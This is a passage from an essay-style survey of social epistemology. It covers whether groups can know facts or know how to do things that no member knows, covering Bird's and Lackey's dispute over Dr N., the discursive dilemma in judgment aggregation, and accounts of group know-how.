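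Unlike Ann and Ben, each expert has all the evidence and could explain the conclusion, but none is convinced of it. The example tests whether knowledge requires belief, and it offers little support for the idea that a group can put together a fact when each member has only part of it.

New evidence can destroy a person's knowledge, and it ought to be able to destroy a group's. Carter also argues that accounts based on joint acceptance, like Gilbert's, struggle to explain how. Suppose all three experts separately read overnight that their equipment was faulty. If the committee believes only what its members have accepted together, it is unclear why their private doubts should affect what it knows before the next meeting.

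### The forgotten article

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, the philosopher Alexander Bird argues that a group can know things if it regularly produces statements, has ways of making those statements likely to be true, and uses them in acting or in further inquiry. The scientific community, for example, produces articles, checks them by peer review, and uses them to design experiments and build devices. Bird requires neither shared belief nor joint commitment. He draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that the division of labour binds people together by making them depend on one another.

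His best-known example is Dr N., who makes a discovery in a field that attracts little interest and publishes it in a journal. A few years later, Dr N. is dead, and everyone else who read the article has died or forgotten it. Professor O. later finds the article by searching the indexes and cites it, and many scientists then read it. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, even when no living person did. He contrasts Dr N. with Dr Q., a recluse who dies without publishing her results, which he says the community never knew. In *Knowing science*, Bird (2022) still treats scientific knowledge as something that the scientific community knows.

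The two stories differ by an article on a library shelf, but the living scientists could have exactly the same thoughts in both. If Bird is right, a group's knowledge does not supervene on its members' minds. It could still supervene on the members together with their dealings and tools, provided that the library counts as a tool.

### Knowing and being in a position to know

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, replies that the community in this story is in a position to know Dr N.'s result but does not know it. She compares the community to a person with an unopened letter on her desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person could find out about the crime by opening the letter, but until then she does not know about it.

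Lackey supports this with an argument about action. If someone knows something, it is reasonable for them to act on it, and a group can act only through its members. Suppose the scientific community approves a drug that is safe only if Dr N. was right. Some living scientist has to approve it, and that scientist has never heard of Dr N.'s result. The approval could turn out well only by luck. So it is not reasonable for the community to act as if the result were true, and therefore the community does not know it.

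Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, answers that Lackey has described a community whose action merely happens to agree with the result. A person can also know something that has no influence on what she does. He then imagines a community that acts on the result without anyone being aware of it. A reliable automatic system searches old papers for sound findings and passes Dr N.'s result to a second system, which recommends a drug, and an official clicks "approve". Povich considers the approval reasonable. But the official knows that a system with a good record recommends the drug, and her click could be reasonable for that reason alone, whether or not the community also knows what Dr N. found.

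A similar dispute concerns a United Nations commission whose 47 members each enter data into a computer. The computer works out that the birth rate among Latinos in the United States is rising and sends the finding to a newspaper before anyone on the commission has seen it. Lackey points out that if the members had to vote on funding for programmes for Latinos, the finding would not influence their votes. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, reply that asking the members is the wrong way to find out what the commission knows, just as a person caught off guard may fail to give an answer that she knows. The commission could decide in advance to vote for more funding if the rate is rising, and leave an intern who has not seen the figures to press the button.

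Lackey's other argument concerns evidence that undermines knowledge. Suppose that after Dr N.'s death most scientists come to believe the opposite of what he found, repeat it at conferences and approve cancer drugs that depend on it. If the community still knows Dr N.'s result, it knows one thing while believing the contrary. If it has lost the knowledge, individual beliefs can destroy a community's knowledge even though, on Bird's account, that knowledge doesn't require them. Lackey finds this arbitrary. She adds that scientific knowledge would then be scarce, since there are often some scientists who reject a result. Povich replies that the problem is the false belief, because the community could have reliably discovered its mistake by consulting its own published results.

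Koscholke disputes the assumption behind the unopened letter, that nobody knows what they have not accessed. Someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or some other statement is true, even if she has never thought of that other statement. But she can infer this in one trivial step from something she already has in mind, whereas nobody has Dr N.'s result in mind, and a scientist would have to find it.

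Lackey's most effective example, which Hiller and Randall report, involves three Chicago police officers. One knows that a seven-year-old called Jimmy Smith is missing. Another lives next door to Jimmy and saw him leave home that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. The third saw a seven-year-old in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man in a nearby park. Nobody has put these facts together. Any officer could have done so by asking the other two, but it sounds wrong to say that the police department already knows that the boy in the park is very probably Jimmy.

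Hiller and Randall agree, and they give up the idea that a group knows whatever its members could find out. In their view, a group knows a fact only if it has a working structure for gathering facts of that kind. They alter the story so that the officers send their reports to a central computer, which combines them, turns on a light and prints the conclusion. They say the department now knows the conclusion, even if no officer has read the printout. If the computer breaks down without anyone noticing, the department does not know, although the officers have the same thoughts as before. The officers' distributed knowledge is the same in every version, but the versions differ in whether anything has combined it, which the table for Ann and Ben leaves out.

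### A jury and its jurors

Kallestrup takes a position between summativism and Bird's. He argues that groups sometimes know what their members do not, but that a group's knowledge always supervenes on its members' states of mind, their reasoning and the working relations among them.

One of Kallestrup's examples, adapted from Bird, has the same form as the password example. A physicist shows that p is true, and a mathematician proves that p implies q. An assistant has a paper in which the last step, from these two results to q, is already written, and he publishes it once both proofs arrive. At that moment neither the physicist nor the mathematician knows that anyone has proved q, but Kallestrup says that the team knows q. He stresses that the assistant deliberately draws the conclusion. But then it seems that the assistant, who belongs to the team, knows q. If the assistant only checks that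 both proofs have arrived, without reading them, it is less clear that the team has drawn a conclusion.

His other example is a trial for careless driving. The police report, camera footage and eyewitnesses show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant drove the van that hit the victim. Every juror has also heard, from a usually reliable source that is wrong this time, that the defendant was at home. The judge tells the jury to ignore this because it is hearsay. Kallestrup concludes that the jury knows the defendant is guilty but no individual juror does, because as a private person she cannot disregard the evidence that he was at home. In a civil court, which normally admits hearsay, the same jury with the same evidence would not know it either.

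Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine its source, not because it tells us nothing about the truth. If a group could gain knowledge by adopting rules about what to ignore, it could just as well decide to ignore left-handed witnesses. Kallestrup answers that a court exists only under its rules, which have to fit the rest of the law, so a jury cannot change them at will. That answers the example of the left-handed witnesses, but it doesn't explain why ignoring relevant evidence should leave the jury knowing more than its members do, since being entitled to convict does not make the jury's verdict knowledge.

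Kallestrup disagrees with Bird about the library. If it burned down, the scientific community would lose Dr N.'s result although no scientist had changed. Kallestrup takes this to show that the community never knew the result. Hiller and Randall accept a similar consequence. They imagine a Pi Society whose 1,000 members have each memorised a different 1,000 of the first million digits of pi. The society keeps one sheet of paper that lists the members in order. In their view, the members together know all million digits, but would no longer know them if the sheet were destroyed.

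### Knowledge without a knower

Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, thinks collective knowledge can exist without any group that has it. He adopts Karl Popper's idea that knowledge can exist objectively, in a body of evidence and argument, apart from anyone's state of mind. In the cases that interest him, people can produce the evidence only by working together. He requires that the evidence be good enough to support knowledge, that somebody be able to find it, and that somebody be able to recognise it for what it is. Dr N.'s article meets these conditions. A scientist who reads it later comes to know the result because she now relies on that evidence, whether or not "the community" knew it in the meantime.

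Others also distinguish producing knowledge from possessing it. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* proposes that collective knowledge is knowledge that people produce together and then possess as individuals. Duncan Pritchard, summarising his own work in *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, warns that even when other people are an integral part of how a scientist comes to know something, the knowledge may still be hers and not the group's.

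Faulkner's account suits the navigation team well, and it is closer to what Hutchins saw than the description philosophers often give, in which the team knows what no member knows. Hiller and Randall write that nobody in the crew knows the ship's location, and Carter quotes a summary by Lackey in which the crew knows that it is travelling north at 80 miles an hour, which is far faster than such a ship can go. In the team Hutchins observed, the head of the team knows the position by the end of a fix cycle and tells the captain. Both are operative members who know it in their roles, so a summativist can readily say that the crew knows where it is. On Gilbert's account, the crew could believe it by jointly accepting whatever the plotter marks, but that still depends on the plotter knowing the position.

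For a few seconds in each cycle, though, the position is distributed knowledge. The bearing takers have read their sights, but the plotter, who knows where the landmarks are on the chart, has not yet drawn the lines. Each bearing excludes some positions, as Ann's and Ben's facts each exclude some worlds, so plotting a fix is the same operation as filling in the last column of the table.

The deviation card is a harder test, because it held the missing correction while the crew drew 38 lines without it, and probably nobody had the figure in mind. Hiller and Randall could say that the crew knew it, because navigators keep such cards to look things up, as scientists keep journals. Lackey could say that the crew was only in a position to know it, and could cite the 38 lines as proof that nobody was using the number. Kallestrup would presumably leave the card out, as he does the library. For Faulkner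 the figure was knowledge because someone had measured it, the card recorded it, and a trained navigator could find and understand it. Faulkner's description seems to me the least strained, because it explains how the plotter could learn the figure by reading the card, and we don't first have to decide whether "the crew" knew it while getting the sums wrong.

### Which communities are organised enough?

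If Bird is right that a community can know things through its organisation, it matters how much organisation this takes. *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (Pharr, 2025) compares Bird's example of semiconductor physicists with specialists in analytic philosophy. The physicists usually publish in teams of two to twenty, use standard units, theorems and measuring techniques, and produce results that engineers build into computer chips. The philosophers mostly publish alone and disagree about basic matters. In a 2020 survey, specialists in the theory of knowledge split 38% to 37% between the two main positions on what justifies a belief, and only two of the ten questions in their field drew more than 75% support for any one answer.

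Pharr concludes that these philosophers are not yet integrated enough to know things as a community, although he leaves open whether Bird's account is correct. He also notes that neither Bird nor others with similar accounts say how much integration is enough. Team size is an imperfect measure, since twenty co-authors may all understand their result, and then we can explain who knows it without appealing to the group. Dr N. could have worked alone and still left his article where Professor O. would find it. The navigation team would meet almost any threshold for integration, because each sailor needs the previous one's output to start.

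### Where the word "know" is doing the work

Bird and Lackey can agree on every fact about Dr N: the article is on the shelf, no living person remembers it, and a scientist who searches the indexes will find it. They disagree about whether this amounts to knowing, and no observation in the library would settle that. The dispute over the jury is similar, since Kallestrup and Lackey can agree on what the jurors heard and what the judge told them.

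Hiller and Randall (2023), in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, come close to treating part of the dispute as verbal. They allow that groups may have only "belief-proxies", which do the same job as beliefs. A typical mousetrap has a spring, they note, but a device that catches mice another way is still a mousetrap. They also think different groups know things in different ways, some through one responsible official, some through joint commitment, and some through people and instruments that together keep track of a fact.

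Other disagreements concern how groups actually work. Povich's reply to Lackey assumes that searching the literature is a reliable way for scientists to correct their mistakes. Carter mentions a possible objection to Lackey's story that rests on a similar assumption: if the article really were easy to find, scientists who cared about the subject would not all have missed it. Someone could investigate this by counting how often researchers find a neglected result before they repeat the work or build on the opposite conclusion. Pharr's question about how far specialists rely on one another's results is also partly factual. Whether a police department has a computer that combines its officers' reports affects which missing children it finds, whatever we say the department knows.

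Whether we say the department "knew" still matters when people assign blame. If it knew where Jimmy was and sent nobody, it failed to act on what it knew. In Lackey's original story, it is instead to blame for having no reliable way for three officers to learn what the others had seen. Hiller and Randall think an auditor would tell it to change how it combines the officers' reports.

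## Can a group's judgement be read off its members' votes on the same question?

The three police officers each knew something the others did not, and their reports fitted together. When members disagree, many groups vote. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a group that counts votes in the same way on every question will sometimes contradict itself or fail to reach a view, even when every member is consistent. This matters for the claim that a group's view is nothing beyond its members' views, because voting looks like the easiest case for that claim. A committee's view on a question would seem to be whatever a count of its members' views on that question gives.

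### Three judges and a contract

A court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

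Each judge's answers are consistent, but if the court adopts the majority's answer to each question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, and others called it the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to works of 1922 and 1952. Philosophers call the general form the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

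A judge in this court has four consistent ways to vote, so three judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of ballots. The majorities clash in only six of these, which are the six ways of assigning the three ballots in the table to the three judges. But the court cannot rule those six out in advance, and the clash can be worse in other cases. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these conditions, so every condition has two votes out of three, yet all three workers vote against buying the guard.

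### Why changing the way of counting does not help

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. They set three conditions. The rule must work for any combination of ballots in which each member's answers are complete and consistent (universal domain). It must give every member's ballot the same weight (anonymity). The group's view on a proposition must depend only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).

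They also required the group, like each member, to accept either a proposition or its negation, never both, and to accept whatever follows from what it already accepts. They proved that no rule can meet all their conditions for a group of two or more people who must judge two separate propositions and their conjunction, as the court must.

The ballots in the table are enough to prove it for three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, the court's view on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that these are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the court would then have to accept that there was no valid contract and no breach and yet there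 were both. This excludes every rule that meets these conditions, even one that always sides with the minority.

Adding two more judges, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything, adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three propositions, so the argument also holds for any larger odd number of judges. With an even number, the judges may split equally over liability, and a rule that treats both answers alike has to accept both or neither.

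List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the most controversial condition. It requires that the group's view on a question depend only on the members' views on that question, which later writers call independence, and that it depend on them in the same way for every proposition. A court that keeps independence but drops the second demand can avoid contradicting itself. Suppose it answers yes only when all the judges say yes, and no otherwise. In the example it finds no valid contract, no breach and no liability. Its answers are always consistent because the judges all accept liability exactly when they all accept both the contract and the breach.

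So anyone could read this court's judgements off the votes question by question, but a single dissenter could force a no on any question. Some sets of questions are so tightly connected that even this rule fails. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how later authors identified the sets for which any rule that decides each question separately, and never overrides a unanimous vote, has to copy one member.

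The same problem arises with numerical estimates. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who each forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The middle estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the middle estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging does not help, because the average estimates of output per worker and number of workers multiply to €3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about €3,016 billion.

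Their new theorem covers any problem in which three or more questions constrain one another jointly. It replaces systematicity with independence and two further conditions. The rule must be neutral between any two complete sets of answers that divide the group, and the group's view must not change when one more member adopts it. The court that requires unanimity for a yes is not neutral, because one no defeats two yeses but one yes cannot defeat two noes.

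### What each way out costs the court

Real groups do reach consistent views, and List and Pettit explain how by asking which requirement each group gives up. The table shows what several procedures produce from the same three ballots.

| Procedure | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | yes | yes | no | consistency |
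| Majority vote on contract and breach, then derive liability | yes | yes | yes | treating all questions alike |
| Majority vote on liability alone | no ruling | no ruling | no | a full set of answers |
| Accept only what all three judges accept | no ruling | no ruling | no ruling | a full set of answers |
| Judge 1 decides | yes | no | no | equal weight for each judge |

If the judges vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. Under the same procedure, the workers would buy a guard that none of them wants to buy. This approach also needs agreement on which questions are the premises. If the court instead lets majorities settle the contract and the liability, it has to conclude that there was no breach. If it starts from the breach and the liability, it has to conclude that there was no valid contract. Dietrich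 and List think the approach works best when some variables clearly depend on others, and they doubt that anyone can separate the variables this way for the economy or the climate.

If the judges vote on liability alone, they find the defendant not liable, but the court cannot give a reason that a majority accepts. Judge 1 would rule for him because there was no breach and Judge 2 because there was no contract, and the other two judges reject each reason.

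A court that accepts only what all its judges agree on decides nothing here. Larger groups can stay consistent without requiring unanimity. With three questions, a group is consistent if it accepts only answers that more than two thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third then oppose each accepted answer, so even combined, the opponents cannot make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since her views are consistent, so are the group's. On a panel of nine, each accepted answer needs seven votes.

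Letting one judge decide always gives a consistent set of answers, but a different set for each judge. Companies do something like this when they rely on their directors to keep the company's positions coherent, although shareholders can revolt. A more democratic alternative is to choose the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the members' ballots. In the example this gives a three-way tie, because adopting any one judge's ballot means changing four answers on the others, while answering no to everything means changing five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* connects such distance-based procedures to computer scientists' methods for merging conflicting databases.

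A group can also avoid the problem if its judges can stand in a row so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. Majority voting then always reproduces the views of the judge in the middle. Discussion might bring this about, though List and Pettit are unsure that it does. The problem also becomes rare in very large groups whose members judge independently and are more often right than wrong on every question, because the majorities then converge on the truth.

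### What the court's view depends on

In a hypothetical second court, Judges 1 and 3 vote as before, but Judge 2 agrees with Judge 1 that the contract was valid and unbroken. The votes on liability are again no, no and yes. If both courts derive liability from the premises, the first finds the defendant liable and the second does not, because only one judge in the second court thinks he broke the contract. Someone who knew only how each judge voted on liability could not tell which court had reached which verdict.

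So the court's view on liability supervenes on all of its judges' ballots together with the procedure, but not on their views on liability alone. Two courts that match in both ballots and procedure always reach the same verdict. List and Pettit's *Group agency and supervenience* calls this dependence "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" and presents it as a form of individualism. It fits with Kallestrup's view that what a group knows supervenes on its members' minds and their working relations.

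Judges may not vote as they believe, however. If the court derives liability from the premises, Judge 1 can see that the defendant will lose if everyone votes sincerely. She thinks he should go free, so she has a reason to vote that there was no valid contract, although she believes there was one. Only Judge 3 would then vote that there was a contract, and the defendant would go free. Dietrich and List prove that a rule that works for all ballots can prevent such tactics only if it decides each question separately. It follows that a rule cannot be consistent on connected questions, treat members and their views evenhandedly, and never reward a false vote. They add that members may not know enough about the others' votes to profit from this, or may care about being truthful. If some do vote tactically, two courts whose judges have the same beliefs about the case can reach different verdicts,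 so a full account of what determines the verdict has to include the judges' aims and their guesses about one another.

### Agents in their own right

The problem also arises over time. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June, after another, that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes that too, the party has to overrule its members or take back an earlier promise. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls groups that hold themselves to reason in this way social integrates, and argues that they are subjects with intentions, and even institutional persons.

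List and Pettit developed the argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011). To act effectively, a group needs consistent views that settle the main questions it faces. It can form such views only by sometimes departing from what its members think on a particular question. Asking the members what they think about that question is therefore a poor way to predict the group or argue with it. List and Pettit conclude that such groups are "agents in their own right", but they take this autonomy to concern what we can know and explain, and accept that nothing exists in the group beyond its members.

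All three worker-owners may tell a salesman that they don't want the guard, and the company may still buy it. To predict that, he would have to ask each of them about the danger, the guard and the pay, and find out how the company combines their answers. But these are still facts about the workers and the rule they follow, which suggests the objection that there is nothing here beyond individuals following a decision rule.

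Alexander and Morley (2021) make a version of this argument in *Accounting for groups*. They argue that List and Pettit need the false assumption that a group is reducible only if it satisfies systematicity. Their evidence comes from interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. In 1995 the predecessor had three years to produce a core set of standards, or stock exchange regulators would not endorse any of its work. Its members approved a standard on financial instruments that was copied almost word for word from its American counterpart, after spending little time on the content. Their decision did not follow from their views on the standard's individual parts, but it can be explained by what each member feared.

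The later board also violated other conditions. Its members did not have equal influence, partly because native speakers of English could argue more forcefully. Interviewees recommended one another, and the study covers a single organisation, so it cannot show how common such cases are. But one good case is enough to show that systematicity can fail where individual motives explain the outcome. List and Pettit could reply that explaining a past vote is easier than predicting the next one. That reply defends a claim about prediction, which is weaker than "agents in their own right" suggests.

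*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) raises another objection, that a group may believe something because its members hold some attitude weaker than personal belief towards that same proposition. Judges 1 and 2, for instance, may accept liability as the court's ruling and sign the judgment while privately disagreeing. We could then read the court's view off its members' attitudes to liability. I think this is right about the court once it has ruled. But the two judges accept the ruling only because the votes on contract and breach produced it, so their acceptance does not explain how the court reached it.

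How later judges treat such a ruling might also be evidence. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks at cases in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma. On its account, if later judges gave premises that only a minority of the justices supported as much weight as reasoning that a majority supported, this would imply that the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave the majority's reasoning more weight, this would favour a reduction to the justices' minds. But we should also expect equal weight if later judges simply follow the published opinion without counting who agreed with which part.

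In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is real or a fiction. We can do without it for the three judges, at least, because a clerk could list the verdict for each of the 64 combinations of ballots, and the list would predict every ruling without mentioning what the court believes. Nobody could write such a list for a company with thousands of employees and decades of recorded decisions, so it is sensible to follow List and Pettit and treat the company as a single agent. The company is larger and more complex than the court, which makes it harder to predict from its members but gives no reason to think that its decisions depend on anything besides its members, their records and their rules.

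## Can a company know how to make something that no employee knows how to make?

Any of the three judges could have explained how the court reached its ruling, but in manufacturing it can be hard to find anyone who could explain how a whole product is made, even a simple one. Read (1958) claimed in *I, Pencil* that no single person knows how to make an ordinary wooden pencil, although American factories were making about one and a half billion of them a year.

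Leonard Read, who ran a foundation that promoted free markets, traced a pencil's materials to their sources: cedar from Oregon and northern California, graphite from Ceylon, clay from Mississippi, and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies for the eraser. Loggers need saws and rope, so he also counted the people who make steel and grow hemp. He wrote that none of these people, nor the president of the pencil company, contributes more than a tiny part of the know-how.

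Whether he was right depends on what counts as making a pencil. An experienced factory manager may well know how to turn cedar, graphite, clay and lacquer into pencils once she has bought them, though she could not mine the graphite. If making something includes making all its materials and tools, nobody knows how to bake bread in a modern kitchen either, since nobody could build the oven from ore. The jet engine maker is a more interesting case, because no employee knows how to do all the steps that the company itself carries out.

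### How people use knowledge they lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. He mainly meant temporary local facts, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is sailing half empty, rather than scientific knowledge. He argued that central planners cannot collect these facts as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality.

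His example of how people cope is the price of tin. Suppose a factory coats each food can with one gram of tin. At $20 a kilogram the coating costs 2 cents, and an equally good lacquer costs 2.5 cents, so the factory uses tin. Then a mine floods on another continent and the price rises to $30. The tin coating now costs 3 cents, so the manager switches to lacquer. This frees a gram of tin per can for people who have no good substitute, though she may never hear about the mine. She would have made the same switch if a new use for tin had raised the price. Hayek compares people in her position to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

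Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the scattered information could conceivably have found the same solution as the market, so he did not think the market arrives at anything beyond what those facts imply. He argued that no such mind exists and that prices make one unnecessary.

A specification plays a similar role inside a factory. To make a pencil, workers glue a lead between two grooved strips of cedar. Suppose the finished lead is 2 mm thick, so each strip needs a groove 1 mm deep. Leads shrink when they bake, say by 5%, so the press has to push the soft mixture through a hole about 2.1 mm wide. The grooving machine operator needs the 1 mm figure and the press operator needs the 2.1 mm figure, but neither has to know the other's figure or the reason for their own.

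The price of tin comes out of many people's buying and selling without anyone having to work it out, but somebody had to find out that a 2.1 mm hole goes with a 1 mm groove. So when a company works from specifications, someone knows, or once knew, how some of the parts fit together.

### The space shuttle

Philosophers disagree about what know-how is. Some hold that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. Others follow Gilbert Ryle, who thought that people show know-how by applying the standards of an activity as they go, not by first reciting its rules. On either view, know-how helps explain why someone reliably succeeds, and groups reliably succeed at things too.

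The usual example of group know-how is Alexander Bird's imagined version of NASA. A planning committee divides up the work of building a space shuttle. A programmer writes the software, a chemist makes the fuel and an aeronautical engineer designs the fuselage. Each knows a good deal about one task and nothing about the others, and together they build the shuttle. It seems that NASA knows how to build a shuttle and that nobody at NASA does.

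Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested whether ordinary speakers would say this. They recruited 116 Yale students and faculty outside a dining hall and gave them short stories, including one very like Bird's. On a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"), some participants rated whether the organisation knew how to build the shuttle, others whether each member did, and others whether any member did. The researchers pooled the shuttle results with those from three other stories, but Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Collective practical knowledge is a fragmented interrogative capacity*, reports separate averages for the shuttle of 6.48 for the organisation, 1.68 for each member and 3.10 for any member.

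The mean of 3.10 matters most, because a summativist needs only one member who knows how. It is below the midpoint of 4, but the answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.07), so some readers probably thought a member might know how. In the story, no single person works on every part of the shuttle, but a chief engineer could understand all the parts without working on them. Still, people plainly found it natural to credit the organisation with know-how, whatever they thought about its members.

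Both statements about NASA could also be true for an uninteresting reason. Habgood-Coote points out that the members of a university department can surround a building together. None of them knows how to do it alone, but each may know exactly how the department can do it. The department's know-how is no more mysterious than that of the four people carrying the piano. The shuttle case is puzzling only if the stronger claim is true, that nobody at NASA knows how *NASA* can build a shuttle.

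### Two rowers

Birch (2018), in *Joint know-how*, starts with a group of two, the Biglin brothers, whom Thomas Eakins painted in 1872 rowing a boat with one oar each. Neither John, in the stern seat, nor Barney, behind him in the bow, needs to know how to row in the other's seat. But even if each knows how to row in his own, the boat may lurch and veer because they pull at different rates. Adding that the brothers must know how to coordinate does not help much, because they would know how to do that together, so it is part of what needs explaining. Birch therefore looks for a set of things that each brother knows how to do individually.

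On his account, the brothers jointly know how to row the boat if and only if five conditions hold. First, John knows how, in certain circumstances, to row in the stern seat so that Barney can easily predict and follow his stroke. Second, provided that Barney also makes his stroke easy to predict and follow, John knows how to watch and anticipate it, and to adjust his own before things go wrong. Third, Barney knows how to make his stroke easy for John to follow. Fourth, Barney knows how to watch John and adjust to him. Fifth, the circumstances that each needs are compatible. The brothers would fail this last condition if John could row only in calm water and Barney only in rough.

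Birch calls this "active mutual enablement" because each rower deliberately makes it easier for the other to adjust. He cites a study of skilled rowers learning to row as a pair, in which the one in the stern learned to keep a steadier rate. Pianists who cannot hear the piano during a duet do something similar when they exaggerate their finger lifts to keep time.

Each of the first four conditions concerns what one person knows how to do. So the brothers' joint know-how consists of individual know-how, although neither knows both jobs. The knowledge of how to fit the two jobs together is also divided between them, since each knows how to respond to the other.

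The members of a group can know how to do something without being able to describe the method, or even believing in it. Experiments on linked rowing machines suggest that a pair could gain power by pulling alternately instead of together, if they could keep it up. Birch imagines an experimenter asking two expert rowers to try this on the water. Both are sure that the boat will become unstable, but their existing skills are enough to keep it steady. He concludes that they already knew how to row that way, even though they believed it was impossible.

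Birch's account covers only some kinds of cooperation. If two people paint separate rooms of a house on separate days, he thinks their planning and individual skills explain the result, without any joint know-how. He says the same of two singers who record their halves of a duet in different places. He also admits that "something qualitatively different is going on" when people say that Apple knows how to make large profits, although small teams inside Apple contribute to those profits.

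### Bands and sports teams

Palermos and Tollefsen (2018), in *Group Know-How*, discuss similar small groups, such as sports teams, jazz players and couples dancing the tango, but conclude that some group know-how cannot be reduced to individual know-how. As Habgood-Coote sets out their view, a group knows how to do something if and only if it can do it responsibly, by reliably applying the standards of the activity, and can do so because its members form a distributed cognitive system. "Responsibly", in Ryle's spirit, means that the group regulates its own performance. The members form such a system when they influence one another continuously, so that nobody can divide the performance into one competent contribution per person.

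In a jazz trio, the pianist may hold a chord because the drummer has slowed down, and the drummer may slow down further because of the chord. Palermos and Tollefsen argue that adding up the players' know-how would leave out this interaction. They also argue that if the trio's know-how were just that sum, replacing any player would change it, whereas a band can replace its drummer and play as well as before.

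A reductionist can answer each point. The new drummer brings the same kind of know-how, so the trio can still know how to play the same music. The objection about interaction succeeds against a list of solo skills, but Birch's list already includes each member's skill in responding to the others. Even if nobody can say which player deserves credit for the pause in the music, the pause would still depend only on the players, their instruments and what each heard the others do.

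### Parts of an answer

Habgood-Coote objects that both accounts suit small groups without a hierarchy. Historians and sociologists also explain events by citing the know-how of much larger groups, such as Britain's computing workforce or a protest movement.

His own account starts with sentences like "six linguists wrote three books", which can be true even if no linguist wrote three, as when one wrote two and the other five wrote the third together. He understands "NASA knows how to build a shuttle" in the same way. To know how to build one is to be able to answer the question "how can we build a shuttle?", and that question has parts, such as how to make the fuel. On his account, a group knows how to do something if some members can answer parts of the question as they work, their answers add up to one complete way for the group to do it, and they can use these abilities together while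 doing it.

He added the last requirement because of an example he credits to Jessica Brown. A string quartet plans to play a Mozart piece from memory. The viola player and the cellist have learnt their parts, the first violinist has learnt both violin parts, and the second violinist has learnt nothing. Between them they know every part, but they can't perform the piece because nobody can play both violin parts at once. They could perform it with the same total knowledge if the second violinist, rather than the first, had learnt the second violin part. They could also record the piece as they are, since the first violinist could record one part and then the other. What a group knows how to do therefore depends on the task and on which member knows what, as well as on the members' total knowledge.

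*Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, an earlier paper by Habgood-Coote, sets a corresponding requirement that the complete answer be available for the group to act on. This distinguishes a pencil company from the economy that supplies it. The company can decide to make pencils and act on what its employees know. Nobody directs the whole economy, and as Read observes, the graphite miner works for reasons other than wanting a pencil. Habgood-Coote suspects that markets fail his requirement because the "invisible hand" acts only metaphorically. If so, the economy produces pencils although no group knows how to make them from scratch.

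### The case for reduction

Habgood-Coote's account allows a group to know how to do something that no member knows how to do. He still calls the account reductive, because it mentions only the members' partial knowledge and what the group is disposed to do with it. Kallestrup also allows for such knowledge, but holds that a group's competences are nothing more than its members' competences in combination.

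This claim is less strict than it sounds, because Kallestrup adopts Ernest Sosa's broad notion of competence. For Sosa, a complete competence requires a skill, a person in fit condition to use it, and a suitable situation. A good rower who is drunk, or whose oar has snapped, keeps the skill but lacks the complete competence. Similarly, a press operator's competence to make leads that fit may include having the right figure pinned to the press. If the members' situations include their documents, machines and colleagues, Kallestrup's claim is close to the view that a group's abilities depend only on its members, their relations and their tools.

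In the 2025 conference talk *On group know-how*, Inoue defends the more demanding view that group know-how reduces to the know-how of individual members. Opponents of reduction usually cite tandem cycling, scientific experiments and orchestras. Inoue replies that complicated cases may obscure the issue, and that simple ones make reduction look much more compelling.

Suppose a gate has a latch at each end and opens only if two people lift both latches at once. One person knows how to lift the left latch, the other knows how to lift the right, and both know to lift on the count of three. The pair seems to know nothing beyond what its two members know. Anyone who thinks an orchestra is different should be able to say what else is added as the group gets larger.

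Either person at the gate could explain the whole procedure, but in a company there may be nobody who can. The gate example therefore does not show that every company's plan is in somebody's head.

### Who knows how wide to make the lead?

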